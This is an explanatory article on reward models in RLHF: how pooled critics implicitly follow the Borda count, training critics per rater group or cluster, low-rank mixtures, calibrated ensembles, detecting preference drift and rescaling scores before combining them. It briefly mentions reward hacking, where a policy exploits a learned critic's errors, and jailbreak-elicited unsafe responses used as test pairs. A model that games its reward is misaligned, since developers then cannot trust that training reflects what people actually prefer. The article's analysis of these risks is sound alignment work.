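# Combining reward models trained on different groups of raters, and detecting when preferences change

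## What reward critics are and why to train several

A reward critic, usually called a reward model, is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like that response. It learns from the judgments of people called raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers use critics to train a language model, called the policy, toward responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning also uses "critic" for a different function, the value function, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as estimating how much reward is still to come from a half-finished response.

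Most developers train a single critic on the pooled judgments of all raters, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes. The alternative is to train several critics on different groups of raters, combine their scores, and keep checking whether the raters' preferences have changed. Several critics can compensate for one another's errors, and training them separately keeps a smaller group's preferences from being lost in an average. These two goals often call for opposite ways of combining the scores.

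### From comparisons to a score

Developers train reward critics on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, sometimes marking whether it is slightly or much better. Developers usually keep only the choice and discard how much better the rater said it was. They ask for choices because people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

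To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the critic predicts that raters are equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by one point, it predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. This doesn't matter when there is only one critic, but it makes it harder to combine the scores of several.

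The critic itself is normally a language model with its word-predicting output swapped for a small layer that returns one number at the end of the response. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, chosen response) − r(prompt, rejected response))

The loss is 0.13 if the critic scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

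The finished critic can filter or it can train. In best-of-n filtering the policy writes n responses, the critic scores them all, and the user gets the top one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets the price of moving. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution: each response's new probability is proportional to its old one times e^(score/λ). Take two responses half a point apart. With λ at 1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring one by about 1.6. With λ at 0.1 it multiplies them by 148. A small error in the critic can therefore become a large change in the policy's behavior.

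### What one pooled critic learns

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one set of scores underlies all the choices and that any disagreement is noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the loss produces when that assumption is false because of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but that the critic never receives as input, such as who the rater is. They proved that a pooled critic implicitly ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

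At the minimum of the loss, the win rate that the critic predicts for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the response's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates. This is also their order by Borda count, because the average win rate is a rescaled Borda count.

Suppose 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Per 100 raters, the points come out like this:

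| Response | From the 60 raters | From the 40 raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of raters put A first. Fitting the loss to these shares puts B about 0.3 points above A, so the fitted critic predicts that raters choose B over A 58% of the time, while the true figure is 40%.

Whether B is the wrong answer is debatable. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, and a developer might well want the response that everyone can live with. Halpern and colleagues say Borda generally favors broad acceptability, and critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness. It is harder to defend letting a data-cleaning step determine the winner. Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training, and in the ideal case that step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts majority contests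 won. A then comes first because it wins both of its contests.

Comparisons also do not record how strongly raters prefer one response to another. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The critic learns to give responses with that information lower scores, which hurts the low-income minority much more than it helps the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ordering of responses by average benefit from pooled comparisons, however many there are, so a better loss function would not fix the problem.

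The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested critics on pairs containing one safe response and one unsafe response that a jailbreak prompt had elicited from a model. A critic trained on the helpfulness data preferred the unsafe response in 52.4% of pairs, one trained on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The hidden context here was the instruction given to the raters rather than who they were, but the training loss treats both the same way.

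The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a critic that can give any response any score. Real critics must generalize from limited data and use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a critic whose score is linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater. Borda is the best available description of what pooling tends toward, but a given critic may not follow it.

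### Why critics disagree

When two critics rank the same pair of responses differently, the cause may be random noise in the ratings, an error in one of the models, or a real difference in what people want.

Ratings are noisier than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so for 73.9% of the preferences they had first marked as strong and 58.6% of those they had marked as slight. Not every change was a reversal, since switching to "about the same" also counted. The sample is tiny, but three days is too short for much of the change to come from a shift in values.

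When critics trained on the same data still differ, the difference is model error. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten critics on the same comparisons with the same settings and got widely varying scores for the same response. Some of that spread may be the arbitrary offset that the Bradley–Terry model permits, but the offset does not affect which response a critic prefers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 critics per task that were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two critics whose underlying models came from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogue. Those models were small by present standards, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases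 from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined critics built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. A Gemma-based critic scored variants of "Love" highest. A Llama-based critic from the same developer scored "Freedom" highest, and because both were trained on the same preference data, the raters cannot explain the difference.

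Raters can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets and found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreement to length, format, prompts open to more than one reading, and similar causes, and only a minority to errors in the responses. Standard critics still favored one response in these pairs about as strongly as in pairs on which all raters agreed.

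How much of this is stable taste remains uncertain, because a difference in length between two responses is compatible both with raters who prefer brevity and with raters who waver. If each person picked a favored side 80% of the time, the repeat rate would be 68%, and four such people with identical tastes would fail to agree unanimously on more than half of all pairs. The two studies used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with only slight preferences, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but noise could clearly produce a good deal of what looks like pluralism. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar caution. In that study, 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected responses, with three people assigned to each prompt. More than one response won a majority on 79% of prompts, but participants accepted 65% of all the responses they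 saw, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. Studies that record who the raters are provide better evidence that groups differ.

The causes of disagreement between critics need separating because their remedies differ. More ratings will average out noise. Model error calls for more comparisons where the critics disagree, critics built on different base models, and a combining rule that gives outlying scores less weight. If the groups really do have different preferences, more ratings only measure the difference more precisely, and someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. Confusing model error with a real difference does the most damage. Taking the median of the critics' scores discards an outlier, whether it comes from a faulty critic or from the only critic that represents a minority. Always favoring the worst-off group protects that minority, but it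 also lets a faulty critic block any response by scoring it low.

*AERO* (2026) and *RewardUQ* (2026) both use the standard division of uncertainty into an epistemic part, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, and an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and does not shrink. The epistemic part is the uncertainty of the critics' averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their separate predictions. If ten critics all predict 50/50, none of the uncertainty is epistemic. If five predict 99% and five predict 1%, nearly all of it is. This division does not separate careless clicking from a 50/50 split in taste, because both count as aleatoric. And if the ten critics were trained on two groups of raters with opposite tastes, the formula counts a real difference as epistemic, even though more data would not remove it.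 Distinguishing these cases requires records of who gave which rating, preferably with some repeated ratings.

### When preferences change

Preference drift is a change over time in what raters prefer when they see the same prompts and responses. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add it to the Bradley–Terry model by letting the score r(prompt, response, t) depend on the date t. A critic without the date treats comparisons from two years ago and last week as equally good evidence, so the change looks like noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a critic, also assumes stable preferences. Son and colleagues did not measure how fast real preferences change, since they simulated drift by switching between existing reward models or between groups' recorded opinions.

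Other changes can be mistaken for a change in raters' preferences. Users may start asking about new topics, or the policy may begin to write responses unlike those the critics learned from. Eisenstein and colleagues found that critics' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, even though no raters were involved. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey on monitoring changing data, calls a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in how answers depend on inputs real drift, so new prompts and new responses are virtual drift.

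A change in who the raters are is harder to classify, because the pool's answers to identical questions do shift. Son and colleagues count it as a cause of drift, but there is good reason to separate it from a change in what individual raters prefer. If the 60% in the earlier example grows to 70% because different people sign up, A rises to 140 points and B falls to 130. The pooled critic then ranks A above B instead of B above A, although nobody has changed their mind. Restoring the old mix of raters might be the right response in that case, but it wouldn't help if the raters themselves had come to think differently.

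A developer therefore first groups the raters and trains a critic for each group, then puts the critics' scores on one scale and combines them. While the system runs, the developer monitors the critics and the raters. If an alarm goes off, the developer diagnoses its cause before updating the critics, because new training data will not fix a miscounted sample of raters.

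## Dividing the raters and training a critic for each group

Separate critics are worth training only if groups of raters judge the same responses differently. To find out whether they do, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a language model without safety filtering (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). Each person scored five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

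After adjusting for the other recorded traits, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are most likely differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in points on the scale. The material was likely to divide people, since every prompt concerned gender and the researchers had the model answer some as a believer in patriarchy or as a Republican voter. Gaps on everyday requests could be much smaller.

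Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which involves no critic, but the experiment still tests whether a group's ratings carry a distinct signal. Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black participants' models was similar. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the outputs. If its scoring is closer to one group's ratings, it will favor the models tuned on that group, so the results are better evidence that the models differ than that one of them is preferable.

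People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found similar disagreement within groups in three datasets of offensiveness labels. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labeled the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

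These findings are compatible with real group differences. Wang and colleagues treat each judgment as the sum of an average for the item, a shift for the rater's group and a remainder specific to the rater. Suppose a group is ten percentage points more likely than everyone else to call a comment offensive. The square of that shift is 0.01, while the personal variance in a yes-or-no label might be 0.2, so knowing the group barely improves a guess about one person. Averaging over 30 members cuts the personal variance to under 0.007, which is smaller than the squared shift, so the group difference becomes easier to detect. In their experiments, telling language models about a rater's demographics did almost nothing to improve predictions of individual labels, but it reduced the error in predicted group averages.

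A critic for a demographic group can therefore estimate the group's average preferences reasonably well and still predict a particular member's preferences poorly. A developer who wants the critics to capture most of the disagreement among raters will probably have to divide the raters by something other than demographics.

### Declared groups

The simplest method is to ask raters about traits that seem relevant, split the comparisons by those traits, and train one critic on each part with the usual loss. This requires a declared trait for every rater and enough comparisons in every group, but groups quickly become small as traits are combined. Two genders, five age bands, three political positions and four ethnicities make 120 combinations. A sample of 1,095 people spread evenly would put about nine in each, and real samples are less even. For example, only 138 of Ali and colleagues' participants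 were Black.

Groups can share most of a model instead of each training their own. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, did this for classifiers of toxic comments. A shared encoder turns the comment into a vector h(comment), and the model adds one learned vector for the rater's group and one for the group that the comment is about:

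z = h(comment) + rater-group vector + target-group vector

Two small output layers, one for the rater group and one for the target group, take z as input, and the model sums their outputs. Each rating updates the shared encoder and only the parts that belong to its own two groups. A small group therefore benefits from an encoder trained on everyone's ratings, without other groups' ratings overwriting its own layer. The method needs group membership but not raters' identities. A developer could build reward critics the same way by dropping the target-group part and training the rater-group layers on comparisons, although Gupta and colleagues did not test that.

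On a hate-speech dataset, their model reached an average F1 score of 0.65 across groups, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. A model that received the rater's group as extra text reached 0.55. Keeping every individual rating, instead of reducing each group to one label per comment, helped slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03. Ali and colleagues saw a larger effect when they tuned models on pooled toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, but taking the majority vote reduced it by only 0.158. Since averaging also leaves a single label per response, the extra labels cannot account for most of the gain over majority vote. The disagreement inside each group is therefore still worth keeping after the raters are split into groups.

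### Clusters found from the ratings

If raters won't declare their traits, or nobody knows which traits matter, the ratings themselves can define the groups. The developer then needs an identifier for each rater, which can be a pseudonym, and several comparisons per person. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting a model for each group:

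1. Choose a number of clusters and start with one critic for each.
2. For every rater, multiply together the probabilities that a critic gives to the choices this person actually made. Do this for each critic, and assign the rater to the one with the highest product.
3. Retrain each critic on the comparisons from the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

They tested the algorithm on 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of preferences and half with another. By the fourth round it had sorted everyone correctly, in all three of the datasets they tried. (Chakraborty and colleagues then train the policy for whichever group it serves worst, the max-min objective in the paper's title.)

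Real raters will be harder to sort. The simulated ones formed two equal groups, and the researchers fixed the number of clusters at two in advance. Human raters are also noisy, and only the pairs on which the critics differ help to place them. Suppose two groups have opposite preferences on a fifth of all pairs, and people follow their group's preference 80% of the time. Someone who has rated five pairs has typically seen one informative pair, and the algorithm will misplace that person 20% of the time. The error falls to about 10% with 15 ratings (three informative pairs) and to about 2% with 45. In Ali and colleagues' study, each person rated only five responses, which is too few for this method.

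The clusters also come without labels. The algorithm finds whatever split best explains the raters' choices, which might be between raters who prefer short answers and those who don't, or between careful and careless raters. Somebody should read the pairs on which the critics disagree before treating a cluster as a group whose preferences deserve to be represented.

### Raters as mixtures of shared reward functions

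A cluster forces each rater into one group, although many people will fall somewhere in between. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead train a small set of reward functions that all raters share and give each rater a vector of weights over them. Rater i's critic is

score for rater i = w₁ × R₁(prompt, response) + … + w_B × R_B(prompt, response)

where B is the number of shared functions and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. This is a low-rank model: if one wrote every rater's score for every response in a huge table, the model would assume that a few underlying rows are enough to reconstruct all the others.

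Suppose one function rewards detail and the other brevity, and response A beats response B by 2 points on the first but loses by 1 point on the second. For a rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a 75% chance of choosing A. For a rater with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A trails by 0.4 points and the chance is 40%.

Training fits the shared functions and every rater's weights together, using the ordinary comparison loss. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each rater first, so that prolific raters don't have an outsized effect. In their experiments, they left an existing reward model unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of it as the shared functions. For a new rater, the functions stay fixed and only that rater's handful of weights needs fitting.

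They compared the method with a pooled critic on three datasets. These are the accuracies on raters who had not contributed to training the shared functions:

| Dataset | Comparisons per new rater | Pooled critic | Low-rank critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new raters | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations, 643 new raters | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

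The simulated users are the least informative test, because Bose and colleagues created them as weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. The Reddit figures are for functions trained on 150 comparisons from each of 20 other raters; with 100 each, the pooled critic did worse and the gap was about 6 points. The PRISM result is the most impressive but also the hardest to explain, because about four comparisons per person produced a gain of 10 points, while fifty produced a smaller gain. PRISM has participants from 75 countries, so there may be more variety to capture, but the result deserves a replication before anyone uses it to decide how much data to collect. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a separate finding that ten comparisons are enough to place a new rater.

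Freedman also allows negative weights, which can represent a rater who dislikes what one of the functions rewards. With non-negative weights, the model could only give that function zero weight for the rater, unless another function happened to reward the opposite. The same design makes it easy to refit raters' weights as their preferences change.

A developer can get group critics from such a model by averaging the weights within a declared group or by clustering the weight vectors. Because the scores are linear in the weights, a critic with a group's average weights gives each response exactly the average of the group members' scores.

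Sharing an underlying reward model does make the ensemble less useful for catching errors, its other purpose. If that model scores confident nonsense too highly, all the critics built on it may do so too, and no way of combining their scores will reveal the problem. Critics that share an encoder have the same weakness.

### Ensembles that need no rater identities

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't divide raters into groups or use their identities. They argue that people's preferences depend heavily on context and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They design their ensemble of critics to reproduce the disagreement among raters. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, critics with 60% of the ensemble's weight should score A higher. The data must include several votes on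 each pair but need not record who cast them.

Formally, let p* be the share of raters who prefer the first response in a pair, and let p̂ be the total weight of the critics that score it higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that the starting policy writes. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

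If each critic reproduces one rater's preferences perfectly, an ensemble of size O(1/ε) is enough to keep the calibration error within ε, however many raters or prompts there are. When k raters are drawn at random, the share of their critics that favors the first response in any pair is a sample proportion with variance p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected calibration error is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k raters must have an error that low. Setting k to 1/(4ε), rounded up, keeps this bound within ε. For ε = 0.01, that means 25 critics. With eight critics the bound is about 0.03, a typical error of 18 points, though a well-chosen eight could do better.

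The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, since nobody observes a rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and exactly known vote shares. The problem is hard because the shares must be consistent with one another. Every consistent ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%, and no population of consistent raters could produce three shares of 70%. With many responses, there are far too many such constraints to check. An algorithm that could find perfect ensembles could also decide whether any given set of shares is possible, which is NP-hard.

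In practice they build the ensemble one critic at a time:

1. Train the first critic to match the observed vote shares rather than majority labels.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's share p̂ from the observed share. What remains is the residual.
3. Train a new critic on the residuals, leaving the earlier critics unchanged.
4. Add it to the ensemble, readjust all the weights to minimize the error, and return to step 2.

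Training stops at a chosen size or when the error on validation data no longer falls. Each new critic costs one more training run.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight critics this way on each of four datasets, three with human raters and one with ten reward models acting as raters. They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, two to four critics were enough to beat the best possible score for a single critic that always picks the majority's choice, and improvement tapered off at around six. That score is easy to beat because such a critic counts as predicting 100% on a 60/40 pair, for an error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry critic can predict 60%. The advantage of the ensemble is that each critic gives a definite preference and can be used to train its own policy, but it isn't clear that the ensemble predicts vote shares any better than one probabilistic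 critic would.

An ensemble could match the overall votes and still contain a critic with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues give each critic a disagreement score, the probability that it and a randomly chosen rater rank a random pair differently. They call a critic an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score plus (β + 1)√ε. They prove that for any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight in an ε-calibrated ensemble, and that removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

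The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, one of the datasets tested, the average majority was only 63%, so even a critic that always sided with the majority would disagree with raters 37% of the time. With β = 3, a critic would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to be an outlier, which is impossible. When people mostly agree, the rule can remove a critic that represents a real minority. Suppose 10% of raters hold the opposite view to everyone else on every pair. Their critic has a disagreement score of 90%, against 10% for the majority's critic, so with β = 3 and a well-calibrated ensemble it is an outlier. Removing it adds only about 0.01 to the calibration error, because a small group has little effect on average squared error. A developer should therefore look at what an outlying critic prefers before deleting it.

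Without rater identities, votes on pairs of responses also may not be enough to determine the true mix of raters. Suppose raters split 50/50 on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favorite. But the same split also arises if equal numbers hold each of the six possible rankings, and then B is the favorite of a third. In general, infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same vote shares, and more votes of the same kind will not narrow them down. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to find any ensemble that reproduces the votes rather than recover the true groups.

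That may be acceptable for training a policy, but it makes later changes hard to interpret. If A's share against B rises to 60%, some of the people who favored C must have changed their minds in the first population, but in the second the change could have come from people who favored B or from people who favored C. The critics don't help identify who changed, because each one after the first corrects the errors of the critics before it and need not correspond to any set of people. A new training run might also divide the same votes among the critics differently. Anyone who intends to monitor preferences should store a pseudonymous rater identifier with every rating, even if the critics never use it.

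### Checking that the critics differ

However the developer forms the critics, they may turn out to be near-copies of one another, or to differ only because of noise. The most direct check is to test every critic on every group's held-out ratings. For two groups the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Critic | Accuracy on group 1 | Accuracy on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on group 1 | 72% | 61% |
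| Trained on group 2 | 63% | 69% |
| Trained on everyone | 70% | 65% |

The useful comparison is within each column, because one group's ratings may be noisier than the other's and harder for any critic to predict. Here each group's own critic predicts it best. If the first critic had predicted both groups best, the second would probably just be a worse model, perhaps for lack of data. If the pooled critic had predicted both best, the harm from training each group's critic on less data would have outweighed the gain in fit.

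A pooled critic's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a minority group. Chakraborty and colleagues trained pooled critics on simulated groups of different sizes. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the critic was right on 71.6% of the majority's comparisons and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. On a test set with the same ten-to-one mix, its overall accuracy would be about 69%, close to its accuracy on the majority alone.

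The held-out ratings should come from people whose ratings were not used in training, since otherwise a critic may do well by learning a few individuals' habits. The sample also has to be large enough. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 10 points is convincing and a gap of 2 is not. A useful control is to divide the raters at random into groups of the same sizes and train critics on those. The real groups' critics should have a clearly larger advantage on their own raters than the random groups' critics have on theirs. If the groups come from clustering, the control must run the whole clustering procedure on data with shuffled rater identifiers, because the algorithm will find some division even where no real one exists.

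A second check needs no ratings. The critics each rank the same set of responses, and the developer computes Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for every pair of critics. It equals the share of response pairs that the two critics order the same way minus the share that they order differently, so a τ of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of pairs. Halpern and colleagues did this with 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that their critics ranked the responses differently, though the differences were smallest on the Reddit summaries, their smallest dataset. They also compared the critics' top choices for a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts. The responses that five of the critics ranked first were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in length and emphasis. At least on that prompt, the critics' preferences differed more in style than in values.

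If two critics rank responses differently and each predicts its own group best, they probably reflect a real difference between the groups. If neither has an advantage on its own group, the low correlation is more likely due to noise or model error. A critic that scores at random, for example, would have a τ near zero with every other critic. Two critics with a τ close to 1 may as well be merged, which gives the combined critic more training data.

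## Putting the critics' scores on one scale

Once the developer has critics that really differ, the obvious way to combine them is to average their scores. Suppose three critics score two responses, x and y:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Critic 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The mean score is higher for x, although two of the three critics score y higher. Critic 1 determines the result because its scores are further apart. Whether it should have that much influence depends on what a five-point gap means, and Bradley–Terry training makes such gaps hard to interpret.

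### Why raw scores are not comparable

Adding a constant to all of a critic's scores changes none of its predictions, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

These offsets don't affect which response has the highest mean, since adding 10 to one critic's scores raises the means of x and y equally. They can change which response has the highest median, which otherwise seems like a good way to limit the influence of one extreme critic. With the scores above, the median is 0 for x and 1 for y, so y wins. Adding 10 to both of critic 2's scores leaves its predictions the same, but x then has scores of 5, 10 and 0, and y has 0, 11 and 1. The medians are now 5 and 1, so x wins. The minimum is just as arbitrary, because a critic with a low enough offset always has the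 lowest score.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum of such scores "meaningless" for this reason. When they trained their own ensembles, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the center of every critic's scores toward zero. Critics trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free offset and don't need the penalty.

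After the offsets are removed, the critics' scores can still be on different scales. The gap between two scores is the log-odds of raters' choices, so it depends on how consistently the raters choose. If 99% of a group would pick A over B when paying attention, the gap is 4.6 points. If a fifth of the group's judgments are random clicks, A's share falls to 89% and the gap to 2.1 points. The group's preferences are the same, but its critic now has less than half as much influence on the mean.

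Raters can also choose consistently when their preferences are weak. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error in a response with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that critic training keeps only a score for each response and drops the variation in how raters evaluate it.

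Training choices affect the scale too. If a critic can fit all its training comparisons, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so longer training spreads the scores further apart. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the raters compared. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A to B, but B won the Borda count. A critic trained on comparisons among all three responses would put B about 0.3 points above A, while one trained only on comparisons between A and B would put A 0.4 points above B.

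### Ways to rescale the scores

Each of the common remedies discards some information. Averaging the rescaled scores in the three-critic example gives these winners:

| Rescaling | Winner | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a reference response's score | x | The offset |
| Standardize within the prompt | y | The offset and the critic's overall spread on that prompt |
| Replace scores with ranks | y | The offset and the size of every gap |
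| Convert to the probability of beating a reference response (here y) | x, with 51% | The offset and most differences far from the reference |

Subtracting a reference response's score makes zero mean "as good as the reference" for every critic. The median and minimum then make sense, but a critic with widely spread scores still dominates the mean. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that subtraction alone did not change the results of reinforcement learning with one critic. This is expected in theory, because subtracting the same amount from every response to a prompt cannot change which policy is best.

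They therefore went further and converted the scores to probabilities. For each critic, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that a rater prefers the response to the reference. They take the logarithm and add up the results:

combined score = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference according to every critic, provided that the judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The function is nearly flat above the reference and nearly a straight line below it, so improving a bad response raises the score more than improving a good one. With λ at 1, moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies the odds that the policy produces the response by about 10 if it trains on raw scores, but by only 1.01 with transformed scores. A learned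 critic probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the flat part also limits reward hacking.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the sum with one critic for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Compared with the best weighted average of raw scores they tried, the sum produced more responses that were both more helpful and more harmless than the starting policy's. A larger critic judged the responses. It was trained on the same kind of data as the smaller critics, so it may share some of their errors.

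The choice of reference can change which response wins. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores, without a reference, gave worse results than no transformation. In the three-critic example, if y is the reference, the sum is −2.63 for x and −2.08 for y, so y wins. If x is the reference, the sum is −2.08 for x and −5.63 for y, so x wins.

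Standardizing needs no reference. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use it in a method that chooses among several candidate responses with several reward models. For critic m and prompt s, the formula is

standardized score = (R_m − mean_m(s)) / sd_m(s)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all of that critic's scores for the prompt's candidates. In the example, each critic gives its preferred response 0.71 and the other −0.71, so y averages 0.24 and x averages −0.24.

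With two candidates, standardizing amounts to a majority vote, because it removes the size of each critic's gap. With more, it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, but the result depends on the other candidates. Suppose we add a third response, z, which critic 1 scores 0 and critics 2 and 3 score −10. The standardized scores that critics 2 and 3 give x and y are now nearly equal, and x wins. That may be sensible, but it means that adding a response nobody would choose can change which of two good responses wins.

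When a critic gives the candidates nearly identical scores, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. Zou and colleagues partly avoid this by having each critic score several reworded versions of every response. The standard deviation then includes the variation between rewordings, so differences smaller than that variation stay small.

The same question arises during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and standardizes their total scores. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into code, notes that the component with the highest variance can then dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward separately before adding them. Suppose there are two yes-or-no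 rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither. GRPO gives the other response a training signal of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO reached up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on competition mathematics. That test rewarded correctness and length, so it doesn't show how well GDPO works with critics that disagree about what people prefer.

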